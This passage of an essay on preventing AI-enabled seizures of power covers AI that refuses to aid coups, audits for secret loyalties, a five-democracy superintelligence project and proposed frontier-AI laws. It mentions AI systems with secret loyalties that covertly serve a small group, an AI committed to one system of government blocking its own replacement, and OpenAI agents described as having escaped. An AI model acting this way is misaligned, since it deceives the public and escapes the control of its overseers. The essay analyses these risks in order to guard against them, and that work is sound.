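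Even if many actors kept one another from winning decisive power, their own people might still have no share in decisions. Eighteenth-century Europe had many competing states, but most were monarchies in which ordinary people had no vote. Competition between AI companies or countries would protect pluralism best if people could leave one for another, or if some were democracies that the rest had reason to imitate.

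### Can anyone bind the winner beforehand?

Once a group has decisive power, nobody can force it to share that power, so any binding limits must be in place beforehand. One such limit could be AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI could range from a tool like a hammer that does whatever its user wants to a being with goals entirely its own. He favours something in between, and thinks how AI behaves during an attempted power grab or constitutional crisis will be especially important. An AI that refused to plan a coup could replace part of the check that disobedient soldiers and officials used to provide.

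The main weakness of this idea is that somebody controls the AI's training. Developers who can retrain the AI can remove its refusal when they want its help, but if nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct a mistake in its design. The "strong default" essay adds that an AI permanently committed to protecting liberal democracy might also stop people from replacing it with a better system of government. The essay suggests that laws could require companies to train their AI to value democracy and to open the training to inspection, but admits it isn't clear how to write or enforce such laws.

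Such an AI would also have to judge difficult cases. When Tisza removed Hungary's president by amending the constitution, critics called it an abuse of power and supporters called it a repair. An AI that refused to help would have protected an official whom Fidesz had chosen, but an AI that helped any government with a legal majority would have helped Fidesz in 2011.

Independent experts could also audit AI systems for secret loyalties. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the law or the public but covertly works for a small group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a warning from Forethought's researchers that developers could copy a few compromised systems to create an entire workforce with the same loyalty. Audits would make it harder for a company's leaders to prepare a coup this way, if the auditors knew how to find such loyalties.

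But Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalties could shift power from companies to governments. A well-meaning company might secretly add a way to disable its AI if a government used it to seize power, and an audit would find that too. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback. These audits also don't address open loyalties, such as when a president publicly orders that military AI must obey him personally.

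MacAskill thinks it would be safer for several democracies to build superintelligence together than for the United States to build it alone, because any single democracy might become authoritarian during the transition. Suppose five countries each have a 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of one another.

| Outcome | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| One particular country becomes authoritarian | 20 |
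| At least one of the five does | 67 |
| At least three do | 6 |
| All five do | 0.03 |

If the five countries decided by majority, authoritarian governments would have a 6 per cent chance of controlling the project. If the country that housed the computers could seize them, the risk would be 20 per cent, the same as if that country had built the AI alone. If every member had a veto, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one veto belonged to an authoritarian government. The countries' risks aren't really independent, though, because democracies have often failed in waves.

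MacAskill gives another reason for optimism. The partners would write the rules for the AI's behaviour together, and it would be in each country's interest to forbid the AI from helping a leader overthrow democracy in any of the others. But he accepts that the idea has a "huge tension", because the project might have to shut down its competitors to stay ahead, and would then hold the decisive power it was meant to make safe. He presents it as better than an American project, but not as the ideal.

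Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines an American law to control the most advanced AI. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies need to slow down. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, similar to bank supervision.

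Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and only safety work would be exempt. The delay could make it harder to turn a small lead into a decisive one, because it would slow the use of AI to build better AI. A regulator could also stop companies from training or releasing models above a certain level of capability unless safety had improved to match.

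David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. He argues that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of such rules (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would spare most start-ups at first. But Sacks's objection still has some force, because a start-up would face the costs just as it began to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

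Sacks had made a different objection in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate its escaped agents, because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei considers this a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap is also the best answer to Sacks, because a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, so each has a reason to want a rule that binds them all.

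The rules might constrain companies only weakly, though. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring risk reports but expects that companies could game them, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Evaluators already working inside the companies have not had the same full access as employees, because companies also want to protect their intellectual property. VandeHei and Allen note that the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but that Congress had passed no new law by early December.

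The plan's biggest weakness for shared government is that all five parts restrict only companies. A regulator that can block a company's next model does check that company, but a president who controlled the regulator could block companies that resisted him and approve those that cooperated. A later Congress could also repeal the law, as Fidesz repealed the four-fifths rule. To restrain a government as well, courts and legislators would need enough access to advanced AI to understand how the executive was using it. For this reason, Hadshar favours giving several branches of government the best systems.

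Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a more direct limit a few hours after Amodei published his essay. The Business Times reports that they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Such a limit could prevent anyone from gaining decisive power through AI if it were low enough and everyone obeyed it. But someone would have to enforce it on every company and government in the world, which would take a great deal of power.
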